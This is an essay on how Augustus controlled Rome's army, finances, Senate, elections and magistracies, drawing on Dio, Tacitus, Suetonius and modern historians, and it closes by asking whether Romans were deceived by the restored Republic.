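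Civilians also swore oaths. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Augustus and the Principate*, a set of lecture slides, quotes an oath of 3 BC in which the swearer calls down "utter and total destruction" on himself, his children and all his descendants if he breaks it. The wording comes from northern Asia Minor, and people in Rome may have sworn in different terms.

The only large body of soldiers close to Rome was the Praetorian Guard. Republican generals had kept bodyguards on campaign, but Augustus kept his in peacetime too. In January 27 BC, as soon as the senators had persuaded him not to retire, they voted to pay the Guard twice as much as other soldiers. The slides give the Guard 9,000 men, while the ancient figure is 10,000 in ten divisions. Suetonius says that Augustus never let more than three of its units stay in the city and built them no camp there, so a visitor would not have seen a garrison.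 Augustus was the Guard's only overall commander until 2 BC, when he appointed two prefects, both knights. The Guard's political power became obvious in AD 41, when it chose an emperor.

The handover of AD 14 shows how people ranked these things. Tacitus writes in *The Annals* that the consuls were the first to swear allegiance to Tiberius, Augustus' stepson and adopted son. The prefects of the Guard and of the grain supply followed, and then the Senate, the soldiers and the people. Tiberius summoned the Senate in a modest edict that relied only on his tribunician power, but he had already given the Guard its password, posted sentries and written to the armies as their ruler. Tacitus remarks that Tiberius hesitated only when he spoke in the Senate. Tacitus disliked Tiberius and is a poor guide to his feelings, but the password and the letters were public acts that a historian could check.

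The soldiers seem to have understood that the emperor controlled the army. The legions in Pannonia mutinied that year over pay and length of service, and Tiberius sent his son Drusus with a letter promising to put their demands to the Senate. In Tacitus's account, they shouted him down. They said it was odd for an emperor to consult the Senate only about soldiers' benefits, and that he should consult it about punishments and battles as well. Tacitus probably wrote the words himself, but the complaint makes sense only if everyone present took for granted that the Senate had no say in punishments or battles.

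### Egypt without senators

Egypt was the only large province that Augustus would not let a senator govern. He sent a knight instead, with three legions at first and later two. A man of that rank could not easily present himself as the leader of the state.

Augustus barred senators and leading knights from entering Egypt without permission, a rule Tacitus counts among the secrets of his power. Egypt's grain helped to feed Rome, and a small force holding the land and sea approaches could defend the country against a large army, so anyone who seized it might starve Italy. Tiberius rebuked even Germanicus for visiting Alexandria in AD 19 without asking.

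The arrangement had a weakness, since the first prefect, Cornelius Gallus, was as fond of display as any senator. Dio reports that he put up statues of himself all over Egypt, had his achievements carved on the pyramids and gossiped disrespectfully about Augustus. His friend Valerius Largus accused him, and Augustus took away his rights and barred him from living in the imperial provinces. Others then accused him too, and the Senate voted unanimously that the courts should convict him, exile him and give his property to Augustus. Gallus killed himself before the decrees took effect. Afterwards a senior knight named Proculeius met Largus in the street and covered his own nose and mouth to show that it was not safe even to breathe near him. Once Augustus withdrew his friendship, other accusers and the Senate brought Gallus down without the use of an army or a special court.

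### Generals and glory

A Roman noble went to war partly for reputation. The greatest reward was a triumph, a procession through Rome with prisoners and plunder. It made a man famous among the voters, and the plunder often paid for a temple with his name on it. Augustus could hardly forbid his commanders to win battles, but he could not let other men keep earning such honours while they commanded legions.

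The first awkward case was Marcus Licinius Crassus, grandson of the millionaire who had been Julius Caesar's ally. As proconsul of Macedonia in 29 BC, he killed an enemy king with his own hands. By tradition, a commander who did this could dedicate the dead man's armour to Jupiter Feretrius, an honour that only three Romans, beginning with Romulus, were said to have earned. Octavian, who was rebuilding the god's temple, had never earned it. Ancient writers report the objection that Crassus had not held supreme command. The historian Livy adds that Augustus told him of a linen breastplate he had seen in the temple, whose inscription named one of the three as consul, although every earlier historian had called him a junior officer. If he was consul, Crassus could not cite him as a precedent. But no ancient writer says that Crassus applied for the honour and was refused. Modern historians have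 inferred this from Livy's digression, and some of them doubt it. Crassus celebrated an ordinary triumph in July 27 BC and then disappears from the record.

Triumphs for men outside the ruling family ended in 19 BC. The last went to Lucius Cornelius Balbus, a proconsul of Africa who had fought the Garamantes in the Sahara. This is consistent with only proconsuls still commanding armies in their own right. Agrippa, by then Augustus' son-in-law, refused the triumphs offered to him, and other generals could hardly demand what he had declined. From then on, successful generals outside the family received "triumphal ornaments", the costume and a statue without the procession.

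Under the law of command, a governor of one of Augustus' provinces fought as his deputy, so the victory belonged to Augustus. In 25 BC Marcus Vinicius won a campaign against Germanic tribes, and Augustus took the title *imperator* ("victorious commander") for it. By the end of his life he had taken it 21 times. Augustus also records that the Senate decreed thanks to the gods on 55 occasions, for 890 days in all, for successes won by him "or by my lieutenants under my auspices". In AD 6 the governor Sentius Saturninus received triumphal ornaments for a German campaign, while Augustus and Tiberius took the title *imperator*.

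These arrangements did not remove the danger, and to some extent they moved it into the family. During the Balkan revolt Augustus suspected Tiberius of prolonging the war to stay under arms. In AD 14 Tiberius feared Germanicus, who commanded eight legions on the Rhine and was very popular.

Civilians could also become dangerously popular. Egnatius Rufus, a magistrate responsible for the city's buildings, used his own slaves and some hired men to put out fires. According to Dio, the grateful people repaid his costs and made him praetor ahead of time, and he then boasted that he had handed the city over intact to his successor. Augustus was furious. He told the magistrates to prevent fires in future and later gave them 600 slaves to do it with. Rufus had shown that Rome needed a fire brigade, and in AD 6 Augustus set up a permanent force of watchmen under a knight, so no ambitious senator could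 run it. Tacitus lists Rufus among the men executed under Augustus.

### Whose money was it?

The public treasury, in the temple of Saturn, continued to operate under Augustus, and in 23 BC he assigned two of the ten praetors each year to manage it. He also had an enormous private fortune, built from his inheritance and the spoils of war, above all from Egypt. Suetonius reports that legacies from friends brought him 1,400 million sesterces in his last twenty years alone, and that he spent nearly all of it on the state.

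The provinces paid most of the taxes. Proconsuls collected the tribute in the provinces they governed, but Augustus also sent out procurators, financial agents who were knights or freed slaves. Dio says that they went to every province, including those with proconsuls, to collect revenue and spend it as instructed. He seems to exaggerate their official powers. Tacitus reports that in AD 23 Tiberius declared that his procurator in the province of Asia had authority only over the emperor's slaves and private money, and let the Senate try the man for going further. But a proconsul who stayed for a year must have found it hard to argue with a permanent agent who wrote directly to the emperor. Historians still disagree about whether the taxes from Augustus' own provinces passed through the public treasury or went into separate chests under his control.

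Dio says that the public funds were separate from Augustus's own money in name, but that Augustus spent them as he saw fit. Dio could not tell whether Augustus or the public had paid to repair the roads outside Rome. Augustus had also melted down silver statues of himself and coined the metal. Dio thought he did this to make it look as if the money he claimed to spend was his own.

The gifts were real, and Augustus records them in detail in chapters 15 to 17 of the *Res Gestae*, the source of the figures below. Where he gives an amount per head, the total is that amount multiplied by the number of recipients he reports.

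| Purpose | Million sesterces |
|---|---|
| Six cash payments to citizens in Rome | at least 500 |
| Cash for veterans in colonies, 29 BC | 120 |
| Land for veterans in Italy and the provinces | 860 |
| Cash on discharge, 7–2 BC | 400 |
| Four gifts to the public treasury | 150 |
| Gift to the new military treasury, AD 6 | 170 |
| Total | about 2,200 |

An appendix that someone else added after Augustus's death puts his gifts to the treasury, the people and discharged soldiers at 600 million denarii, or 2,400 million sesterces. This is close to the table's total, so the amounts are consistent with one another, though they all come from Augustus or his household. The true figure was higher, because Augustus says that several of the cash payments reached "never less than" 250,000 people, and the table leaves out twelve distributions of grain that he does not price. The table also includes 300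 sesterces a head that were Julius Caesar's bequest rather than Augustus's own gift.

About two-thirds of the total went to soldiers or former soldiers, even before counting the military treasury. When Tacitus explains how Augustus rose unopposed, he mentions gifts to the troops first, then cheap grain and peace.

### What an army cost

A rough calculation gives an idea of the scale. In the mutiny of AD 14, as Tacitus tells it, a soldier complains that his body and soul are worth ten *asses* a day. Four of these bronze coins made a sesterce, so over a year of 360 days he earned 900 sesterces. The usual modern reconstruction of a legion has ten cohorts, each of six centuries of eighty men, which makes 4,800. For the 25 legions of AD 14:

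25 × 4,800 × 900 = 108 million sesterces a year.

Each figure could be wrong. There were 28 legions for much of the reign. Officers and specialists may have brought a full legion to 5,500, while disease and slow recruiting could have left only 4,000 in the ranks. The pay rate comes from a speech in a history written a century later, although it agrees with other evidence for soldiers' pay. Reasonable choices give totals from 90 million (25 legions of 4,000) to about 139 million (28 legions of 5,500). The army also deducted the cost of clothing, weapons and tents, so the treasury paid out less cash than these totals. But the totals leave out the much higher pay of centurions, as well as the Guard, the fleets and the non-citizen auxiliaries, who were perhaps as numerous as the legionaries, so the full military budget must have been far larger.

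Augustus' gifts to the two treasuries, 320 million sesterces, would have covered the basic pay of the legions for about three years. The total in the appendix would have covered it for 22, half of the 44 years he ruled after Actium. He could not have kept the army as a private possession, as he claimed to have done at nineteen. Taxpayers maintained it, but he had the power to direct public revenue to the troops and enough money of his own to help when the treasury ran short, so both soldiers and treasury officials had reason to be grateful to him.

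### The military treasury

Soldiers were expensive to discharge. Republican generals had obtained land for their veterans through political pressure or by seizing it. Augustus bought land for his in 30 and 14 BC, and he claims to have been the first to pay towns for it. Between 7 and 2 BC he gave veterans cash instead, a total of 400 million sesterces. Syme estimates that this covered at least 40,000 men and perhaps 60,000 to 70,000, or about 6,000 to 10,000 sesterces each.

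In AD 5, after complaints from the troops, the state fixed the discharge bonus at 12,000 sesterces for a legionary after twenty years and 20,000 for a guardsman after sixteen. Legionaries had previously served sixteen years, so they had to serve four more in return for a guaranteed bonus. A legionary's bonus equalled more than thirteen years of basic pay. If half of all recruits died before discharge, with the deaths spread evenly over the twenty years, an army of 120,000 would discharge about 4,000 men a year at a cost of 48 million sesterces. The death rate is only a guess, but the estimate is enough to show that no one could have kept paying such sums out of occasional gifts.

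Augustus asked the Senate for a permanent source of revenue, but nobody could agree on one, and the attempt annoyed everybody. In AD 6 he opened a separate military treasury with 170 million sesterces in his own name and that of Tiberius, which on these figures would have lasted between three and four years. Three former praetors, chosen by lot, managed it. Augustus then told each senator to write down proposals for new taxes, rejected them all and introduced a five per cent tax on inheritances, exempting close relatives and the very poor. He said he had found the tax in Julius Caesar's papers. Dio thought he had chosen it beforehand and asked for suggestions only to make it easier to impose.

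The new treasury also received a one per cent tax on goods sold at auction. When people asked Tiberius in AD 15 to abolish that tax, he replied, according to Tacitus, that the military treasury depended on it. A two per cent tax on sales of slaves, introduced in AD 7, funded the wars and the night watchmen.

Roman citizens in Italy had paid no direct tax on their land since 167 BC, and they hated the inheritance tax. It was introduced at the same time as a famine and serious fires, and people put up posters at night calling for revolution. The senators were still complaining in AD 13. Lexundria's *Roman History, 56*, an online text of one of Dio's later books, describes how Augustus responded. He invited the senators to suggest alternatives and found that they would accept anything except the existing tax. He then announced a levy on land and houses, without saying how much it would be, and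 immediately sent men out to list everyone's property. The senators decided to accept the existing five per cent tax on inheritances.

He won that argument without using a veto or soldiers, and the Senate had in some sense debated the question freely. But he could order a survey of property throughout the state on his own, and the senators had no way to stop him.

The military treasury also made veterans less dependent on Augustus personally. A veteran could now expect a fixed sum from a public fund run by public officials, whatever he thought of the emperor. That made the army more like a public institution. It also removed a motive for civil war, since no other general could promise soldiers as much, and this mattered more to Augustus than the gratitude he gave up. He kept some of that gratitude through his will, which left 1,000 sesterces to each guardsman, 500 to each of the city troops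 and 300, or four months' pay, to each legionary.

### The lists of 23 BC and AD 14

When Augustus fell ill in 23 BC and expected to die, he called the magistrates and the leading senators and knights to his bedside. He named no successor, though they expected him to choose his nephew Marcellus. According to Dio, he handed his fellow consul Calpurnius Piso a book listing the armed forces and the public revenues, and gave Agrippa the ring he used to seal letters and orders.

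This was correct in one respect, because with one consul dying, the other was the head of the state. Piso had fought against Julius Caesar's side in the civil wars, and no one would have taken him for a puppet. In Suetonius' version, which Győri translates, Augustus reported to the magistrates and the whole Senate instead. Either account means that Augustus expected constitutional officials to need the figures and that they did not already have them. Piso had been consul alongside Augustus that year, yet he could not have said how many soldiers Rome had, or what it could afford to pay them, until Augustus gave him the book. Agrippa, who held no consulship that year, received the means of sending orders that people would obey.

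Thirty-six years later the Senate heard a similar document, after Augustus' funeral arrangements had begun. In the Lexundria text it is the third of four books that Drusus read aloud, and it covers military matters, revenues, spending and the money in the treasuries. Tacitus places the reading when the senators were begging Tiberius to accept power and he was protesting that the task was too great for one man. The document listed the citizens and allies under arms, the fleets, provinces and client kingdoms, the taxes, and the regular payments and gifts. Augustus had written it all by hand and added advice not to extend the empire. Suetonius adds that it named the freedmen and slaves whom anyone could ask for the detailed accounts.

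Those names are the most revealing part, because they show that by AD 14 the men who could answer questions about public money belonged to Augustus' household. In the Republic, a senator could take such questions to the treasury and its magistrates. Augustus may not have planned this change, since rich Romans used slaves and freedmen to keep their accounts, and he had a great many accounts. But to take charge again, the Senate would have had to begin by questioning another man's servants. Dio complains, as a historian, that after 27 BC the government did more of its business in secret, and that people distrusted even what it announced because they could not check it.

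At least one of Augustus' advisers valued the secrecy. Sallustius Crispus had passed on the order to kill Augustus' grandson Agrippa Postumus in AD 14, and he feared that Tiberius would let the Senate investigate the murder. According to Tacitus, he warned Livia, Augustus' widow, not to let the palace's secrets, the advice of friends or the services of soldiers become public. He told her that an empire's accounts balanced only if one person handled them.

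Augustus regularly published the accounts of the empire, according to Suetonius's life of Caligula, so senators in most years probably knew a good deal about the finances, though perhaps less about the troops. Tiberius stopped publishing the accounts and Caligula resumed, and Suetonius does not mention the Senate taking part in either decision.

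## What the Senate, elections and magistrates still did

By AD 14 the senators could not have taken back the army or the public accounts without help from Augustus' household. But they still met, passed decrees and tried cases, and citizens still voted for magistrates. Cassius Dio says in *Roman History* 53.21 that all this went on under Augustus, "but nothing was done that did not please Caesar". Dio might mean that Augustus decided everything, or only that Augustus stepped in when he disliked a result. We can test these readings by looking at what senators, voters and magistrates did when Augustus was away, did not care or wanted something else.

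### Who sat in the Senate

Removing senators had been the censors' job, but Augustus took it over. After the civil wars the Senate had about a thousand members, including knights and even former common soldiers. Historians usually date the revision described in Dio's *Roman History, 52.42* to 28 BC. Dio reports that Octavian asked senators to judge their own families and conduct instead of crossing out names himself. He persuaded about fifty to withdraw, then compelled another 140 to follow them. He published the names of the 140 but spared the fifty. Dio remarks that all of them appeared to have left by choice.

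Suetonius (*The Life of Augustus*, 35) reports a story that when Augustus and Agrippa revised the Senate's membership, Augustus supposedly wore a mail coat under his tunic and a sword at his side, while ten of his strongest friends in the Senate stood by his chair. The web essay *Augustan Reforms of the Senate* connects this with 28 BC, but Dio mentions a breastplate under 18 BC. In either year, Augustus evidently thought a senator might kill him.

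Cassius Dio describes how Augustus revised the Senate's membership in 18 BC. Augustus did not want to take the blame alone, so he picked the thirty best men, put them on oath and told each to write down five names, leaving out relatives. One man from each group of five, drawn by lot, became a senator and wrote down five more names. Each round produced thirty senators, so filling even the Senate of 300 that Augustus wanted would have taken ten rounds. After several days he decided that people were abusing the procedure, stopped it and chose the rest himself. He settled for 600 members because at 300 far more senators would have lost their seats than kept them.

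Even so, the expulsions caused scenes in the Senate. Licinius Regulus, who had lost his place while his son kept one, tore open his clothes, listed his campaigns and showed his scars. Articuleius Paetus begged to give up his seat to his father. Augustus revised the list again. He let the men he had expelled wear senatorial dress at festivals and stand for office, and most of them eventually returned to the Senate.

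After the revisions, the Senate still had members who would not flatter Augustus, and Dio says he disliked flatterers as much as disreputable men. When someone proposed that senators take turns guarding Augustus, Antistius Labeo, who had once nominated Lepidus, replied that he snored and so could not sleep outside Augustus's bedroom. But every member had now seen that Augustus could end a senator's career. He also set a minimum fortune for candidates, first 400,000 sesterces and later a million, and made up the difference for some men whose conduct he approved of, so they owed him their seats.

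### What the Senate still decided

Senators often missed meetings. Augustus raised the fines for lateness in 17 BC. Cassius Dio reports that in 9 BC he fixed two regular meetings a month, stopped the courts from sitting at the same time and set a minimum attendance for each kind of decree. So many members broke the rules that he fined one in five absentees, chosen by lot. When too few came, officials recorded the opinion of those present, but it did not count as a decree until a proper meeting ratified it. Many senators apparently no longer found the meetings worth their time, but Augustus probably would not have set minimum attendances if he had wanted only the appearance of a Senate.

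Augustus also made some effort to encourage debate. In 9 BC he posted his draft laws in the Senate and let members in two at a time to read them and suggest improvements. Cassius Dio says he changed some of his proposals after hearing advice. He usually spoke among the last, so that others would give their own opinions first. In 24 BC, according to Dio (*Roman History* 53.28), he promised every citizen in Rome 400 sesterces but forbade anyone to post the edict until the Senate had approved it, though senators were unlikely to oppose such a gift.

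Much of the real discussion moved to a committee of the consuls, one magistrate from each of the other groups, and fifteen senators chosen by lot, all serving for six months. Augustus took most important business to them before he took it to the full Senate. Because the fifteen were chosen by lot and soon replaced, he could not pack the committee, and a large share of the Senate must have served on it over the years. He learned from it what senators would dislike before he committed himself in public. By the time the full Senate heard a proposal, a cross-section of its members had already accepted it.

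In AD 13 Augustus, too frail to attend the Senate often, asked for twenty counsellors serving a full year. Cassius Dio adds (*Roman History*, 56.28) that the Senate voted to treat their decisions as its own if they made them with Augustus, Tiberius, the consuls, the consuls-elect, his adopted grandsons and anyone else he invited. The old committee had prepared the Senate's business, but this one could make decisions in its place. The historian Richard Talbert, whom Lane quotes, calls this the "crowning blow". That may be too strong, because Augustus died the next year and Tiberius changed the arrangement. Even in AD 13, Augustus sent the quarrel over the inheritance tax to the full Senate. He told Germanicus and Drusus to keep quiet, since the senators might take any opinion of theirs for an order from him and vote for it without further thought.

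In the same period the Senate gained new powers. Devereaux, in *Collections*, his blog on ancient history, explains that its decrees acquired the force of law in practice, although a formal statute still needed a vote of the people. The Senate also became a court. It had acted as one a few times in the 40s BC, but it did not try the best-known political cases of Augustus' reign, including those of Primus and of the emperor's daughter Julia. By AD 8 Augustus was letting the Senate try most cases without him, and under Tiberius it regularly heard charges of treason and charges of extortion against governors. Devereaux thinks it was basically fair in extortion cases, but in treason trials emperors usually made clear what verdict they expected.

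### Elections without Augustus, 22–19 BC

After he resigned the consulship in 23 BC, Augustus spent about three years away from Rome, and the elections in his absence were openly contested. The voters chose only one consul for 21 BC, Marcus Lollius, and kept the other place for Augustus, who refused it. Quintus Lepidus and Lucius Silvanus then fought over the vacancy so fiercely that the calmer citizens asked Augustus to come home. He stayed in Sicily, scolded both candidates when they came to see him, and ordered the voters to decide while the two men were away. More fighting followed before Lepidus won. Augustus then sent Agrippa to run the city, but even Agrippa could not settle a dispute over who would take charge as prefect during a festival, and that minor post went unfilled that year.

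In 19 BC the voters again saved a consulship for Augustus, leaving Gaius Sentius Saturninus as sole consul for over six months. This time a more dangerous candidate wanted the vacant place: Egnatius Rufus, the magistrate who had made himself popular by putting out fires. Birley (2000), in *Q. Lucretius Vespillo (cos. ord. 19)*, pieces the story together from Dio and Velleius. He suggests that Egnatius had been aedile in 22 and praetor in 21, and so was seeking higher offices without waiting the legal intervals. Sentius forbade him to stand. When that failed, he swore that he would not announce Egnatius as consul even if the people elected him.

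Rejecting candidates was a genuine republican power of the presiding consul, and Sentius used it to stop the people from electing the man they wanted. Velleius praises him for behaving like a consul of the old days. Rioters committed murders, and the Senate voted Sentius a bodyguard, which he declined to use. The senators then sent envoys to Augustus, who chose one of the envoys, Quintus Lucretius Vespillo, as the second consul. Lucretius was an elderly man whose name had once been on the triumvirs' death lists.

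*Rome without Augustus* leaves open on what authority Augustus made Lucretius consul. Some historians think that he simply appointed him. Birley argues that Sentius probably held a proper vote after the envoys returned, perhaps reading out a letter from Augustus, and that nobody else dared to stand. Birley may well be right, since Dio tends to skip formalities. In that case, the assembly lawfully elected the only candidate.

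Egnatius did not survive long. Velleius says that he gathered a gang of men like himself to murder Augustus, and that he died in prison with them. Birley doubts that anyone planned to travel east to kill Augustus, and so puts the plot after his return on 12 October 19 BC, either that winter or later in 18 BC. Velleius is the only writer to give details, and he hated Egnatius, so the plot may have been much smaller than he claims, or may not have existed.

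These contests were real enough that people died in them. But the voters who kept places open for Augustus were asking for more one-man rule, and the senators also turned to him when order broke down. Dio observed that the Romans quarrelled while Augustus was away and were afraid when he was there. The old nobility benefited from the calm that followed. Two members of the Lentulus family were consuls in 18 BC, and Birley notes that for years afterwards hardly anyone from outside the senatorial families became consul.

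### How the voters lost the choice

Augustus nominated some candidates himself and left the remaining places to the voters, though he tried to keep out men he thought unfit. Candidates bribed voters to win these places, and in 18 BC he banned those who had done so from holding office for five years. In 8 BC the consuls and all the other magistrates were accused of having bought their elections. Augustus pretended not to have heard, since he wanted neither to punish nor to pardon them, but he made future candidates leave a deposit, forfeited if they cheated. On election days he gave a thousand sesterces to each member of the two voting tribes he belonged to, so that they would not want money from the candidates. The voters must have been deciding something for at least the first half of the reign, since candidates would otherwise have had no reason to bribe them.

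In AD 5 a law named after that year's consuls, Valerius and Cornelius, introduced pre-selection of candidates. It created ten new voting groups made up of senators and knights qualified to serve as jurors. These groups voted first, and the candidates they picked were almost certain to win. Devereaux thinks they usually put forward one name for each post. The system cannot have worked very well at first, because in AD 7 there was so much factional disorder that Augustus appointed all the magistrates himself. From AD 8 he stopped attending the assemblies and posted a notice naming the candidates he favoured.

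In AD 14, soon after Augustus' death, the elections moved to the Senate. The people only grumbled. Senators were glad to be free of the expense and indignity of canvassing, and Tiberius recommended only four candidates whom the Senate had to accept. From then on the Senate largely chose its own future members. The assembly met to approve the list, and according to Talbert it still did so in the early third century.

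### The annual offices

The magistracies lost powers at different rates. Most of the changes below come from Dio and Devereaux.

| Office | What its holders still did | What they lost |
|---|---|---|
| Consul | Summoned the Senate, presided over elections, heard some cases | Command of armies |
| Praetor | Ran the courts and, from 22 BC, the public festivals | The right to put on gladiators without a Senate decree |
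| Tribune | Could in law veto proposals and hear appeals | Any realistic chance of blocking Augustus |
| Aedile | Looked after public works and order in the city | Fire-fighting and the grain supply |
| Quaestor | Managed money for proconsuls in the provinces | The treasury at Rome |

Ambitious Romans lost interest in offices that no longer mattered. By 12 BC very few men wanted the office of tribune because, as Cassius Dio puts it, "its power had been abolished". Augustus had the serving magistrates nominate wealthy knights, and the plebs filled the vacancies from among the nominees. In AD 5 nobody would volunteer as aedile, an expensive job with little left to do, so the authorities drew lots among former quaestors and tribunes and forced those chosen to serve.

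The consulship and praetorship kept their appeal because a man had to have held one of them before he could govern a major province, whether for the Senate or for Augustus. Augustus could not add a third consul without offending tradition, so he eventually had the first pair resign partway through the year and a second pair take over. This doubled the number of former consuls he could employ, and it further shortened an office that the founders of the Republic had already limited to one year.

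### The trial of Marcus Primus

Primus was on trial for starting a war that a governor had no right to start on his own, and he claimed the approval of Augustus or of Marcellus. Neither approval should have helped him much in law, because Augustus did not govern Macedonia and Marcellus, a very young man, held no office that could authorise a war. Primus must have expected the jurors to accept a private word from the ruling family as an excuse, which suggests that governors were already acting on such advice.

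Augustus had no formal part in the trial of Primus. He cast no vote and used no veto, but his denial that he had ordered the war left Primus with almost no defence. Some people despised Augustus for interfering, and some jurors voted by secret ballot to acquit Primus.

Historians disagree on when this happened. Dio puts both the trial and the conspiracy that followed in 22 BC. Lane and Devereaux put the conspiracy in 23, as does the web essay *Conspiracy of Caepio and Murena*, and Birley leaves the year open. If the trial took place before Augustus resigned the consulship in the summer of 23, he could have claimed a consul's authority over governors. If it took place in 22, he may have had the superior command that Koehn describes, and Primus was relying partly on Marcellus, who had died in 23 and could not be asked. Dio's date is not secure. Hoyos (1967), in *The Senate under Augustus*,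 mentions the historian Fergus Millar's suggestion that Dio took his conspiracies from a separate book that was vague about dates. This would also explain why Dio places the story of Egnatius' fire brigade under 26 BC, several years too early.

Fannius Caepio led the conspiracy. Dio thought that people might have named Murena, Primus' advocate, only because of his sharp tongue. Both men fled. Murena's brother Proculeius and his brother-in-law Maecenas were among Augustus' closest friends, but neither could save him. *Conspiracy of Caepio and Murena* points out that Maecenas warned his wife, Murena's sister, who then warned Murena. It asks whether the couple would have done that for a man they believed was planning a murder, and whether the affair was really a purge. Dio says he gives the official version because outsiders can never be sure about such plots. The best reason to doubt that version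 is that some jurors who heard the case against the absent men voted to acquit.

Augustus responded with a law that required jurors to vote openly when a defendant was absent, and to convict only if they were unanimous. One juror could prevent a conviction, but without the protection of a secret ballot, he would have to acquit an enemy of Augustus in front of everyone. The rule therefore protected defendants only if jurors were not afraid, and older jurors would have remembered what happened to Silicius Corona after he voted openly to acquit Brutus.

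After the deaths, Augustus allowed the Senate to vote sacrifices as if for a victory. Dio thought Augustus would have silenced his critics if he had not allowed this.

### What Augustus needed from senators

Rome had no professional civil service. Devereaux argues that this was the main practical reason for keeping the Senate, because provincial governors had to be educated men with experience of running something large, and only the Senate could reliably supply them. By his count, the fully developed system needed about ten senators each year as proconsuls and more than twenty at any time to govern the emperor's provinces. Other senators commanded legions.

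If each of the emperor's governors served for three years, he would need about seven new ones a year. With the ten proconsuls, that makes seventeen posts to fill annually, but only twelve men a year became praetor. There were fewer provinces for much of Augustus' reign, so he had more choice, but he could not have left half the Senate idle, and many senators must have served more than once. Augustus created further posts for them, including commissioners for roads and for grain. Suetonius says in *The Life of Augustus, 36–45* that he wanted more men to share in the administration.

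Augustus also needed the senators' agreement. Each of his powers rested on a vote, and a governor or treasury official could obey a decree of the Senate without feeling that he was serving a private master. In 19 BC the senators offered to swear in advance to obey whatever laws he made. He declined. According to Dio, he thought they would keep a law they really agreed with even without an oath, and would ignore one they did not, even after ten thousand guarantees.

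This is the strongest support for historians who deny that the old institutions were only for show. Devereaux calls the republican appearance an illusion, but he also describes the Principate as a partnership between the emperor and the aristocracy, with the emperor as senior partner. The Republic had been a partnership between the Senate and the people, and in his view it was the people who dropped out. The changes to elections fit this view, since most of what the voters lost in AD 5 and AD 14 went to senators. Lane cites a related argument by the historian Amy Russell, who accepts that the institutions survived but thinks the "political culture" changed, meaning how people used and understood them.

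On this evidence, senators decided many careers and court cases, improved some of Augustus's laws and sometimes embarrassed him. In 18 BC, while pressing him to act on the morals of the young, they made pointed remarks about his own affairs. He told them to instruct their wives as he instructed his, and they immediately asked what he told Livia. But after 27 BC neither the Senate nor an assembly took from him a power he wanted to keep, and by AD 14 it is difficult to see how either could have tried. The Senate did turn on a later emperor in AD 68, when it declared Nero an outlaw and he killed himself, but by then the Praetorian Guard had also abandoned him.

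## Whether Romans were deceived

Modern accounts often explain the survival of the Senate and the elections by saying that Augustus disguised a monarchy as a Republic. The word "disguised" can stand for three separate claims. Augustus may have fooled people into thinking that the Senate and the voters were in charge again. Or people may have known who ruled them and put up with it because they feared another civil war. Or they may have lacked a word for what had changed, since *res publica* was used for both the old arrangements and the new ones. Historians tend to conflate these claims because they support all three with the same few texts, many only a sentence or two long.

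### What Augustus said he had done

Augustus gives his fullest account of the settlement in chapter 34 of the *Res Gestae*. He writes that in 28 and 27 BC, after ending the civil wars and while holding power over everything by universal consent, he transferred the *res publica* from his own power to the judgement of the Senate and people. He says the honours he received in return included the name Augustus, a wreath and a golden shield in the Senate house praising his courage, clemency, justice and piety. From then on, he says, he surpassed everyone in *auctoritas*, although he had no more *potestas* than his colleagues in each magistracy.

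*Potestas* is the legal power of an office, and *auctoritas* is the personal standing that makes others follow a man's advice. Under the Republic, as Lane explains, *auctoritas* belonged above all to the Senate, whose influence came from the respect people had for it. Augustus was claiming that kind of influence for himself. Nineteenth-century readers could not have known that he used the word *auctoritas*, because the best-preserved copy of the inscription has a gap there and Mommsen had filled it with *dignitas*, "rank". In the 1920s scholars recovered the original word from fragments of another copy.

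Augustus's claim that he had no more legal power than his colleagues in each office was accurate. Whenever he was consul, the other consul had the same legal power, and so did anyone who shared the tribunician power with him. A Roman who checked the claim office by office would have found nothing false in it. But the claim leaves out what set him apart. For decades he held the powers of several offices together, along with the command of most of the legions.

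Even so, chapter 34 is weak evidence that Augustus deceived anybody. It appeared only after his death, some forty years after 27 BC, so it could not have misled the Senate of that year. In it he also says outright that he had once held power over everything, which he would be unlikely to admit if he were trying to hide that he had been sole ruler.

Augustus sometimes presented himself as a founder rather than a restorer. Suetonius quotes an edict in which Augustus hoped that people would call him the author of the best *status* and that the foundations he had laid would stay in place after his death. Győri translates *status* as "constitution", though it can also mean just "condition". With either meaning, Augustus was publicly taking credit for building something new, since restoring the system of 509 BC would not have required new foundations. Suetonius adds that Augustus made every effort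 to keep the new arrangement from offending anyone, which he could have done without expecting people to overlook that it was new.

### What people wrote in his lifetime and soon after

Hardly any contemporary said that Augustus had "restored the Republic". In an inscription of 29 BC, now lost, the Senate and people honoured Octavian for having *preserved* the *res publica*. He had not yet given any of it back, so whoever drafted the text thought, or was at least willing to say, that it had survived the Triumvirate. The coin of 28 BC mentions only laws and rights, and the calendar from Praeneste breaks off at the key word. According to John Rich, whom Lane quotes, only one ancient text certainly says that Octavian restored the *res publica*. It is a private text, a funeral speech that an unknown man wrote for his wife and had carved on stone.

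The triumvirs had put this man on their death lists, and his wife had pleaded for his life. He says that once the world was at peace and the *res publica* restored, the two of them had quiet and happy times and hoped for children. He does not mention elections or the Senate. For him the restoration seems to have meant that nobody would come to the house to kill him. It would be unfair to call him deceived, because the killing had stopped.

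The poets were franker about who was in charge. In an ode published in the 20s BC, Horace invites Caesar to enjoy being called "father and *princeps*" and ends by calling him leader. This is the earliest surviving use of *princeps* for Augustus. The term was conveniently vague. Cicero had used it for any leading statesman, and Horace later called Augustus the greatest of the *principes*, which implies there were others.

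Ovid went further in a poem he sent in about AD 10 from the Black Sea, where Augustus had banished him. He wrote that Augustus could not stop Ovid from mentioning him in verse, since "Caesar is the *res publica*" and a share of the common wealth belonged to Ovid too. The scholar Louise Hodgson, whom Lane follows, explains that *res publica* literally means the people's property, so if Caesar is the *res publica*, he belongs to everyone, including an exiled poet. Ovid was flattering the man who could bring him home while being rather cheeky. But the joke depends on readers already knowing the idea that Caesar was the *res publica*. If most of them had believed that the Senate and people had run things since 27 BC, the line would have puzzled them or looked like an accusation.

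Strabo, a Greek geographer who lived through the whole reign, wrote under Tiberius that the fatherland had entrusted Augustus with the supervision of the empire and that he became master of war and peace for life. He then describes how Augustus divided the provinces between himself and the people. Strabo evidently saw no contradiction between this division and Augustus's lifelong power, and he does not write as if exposing a secret.

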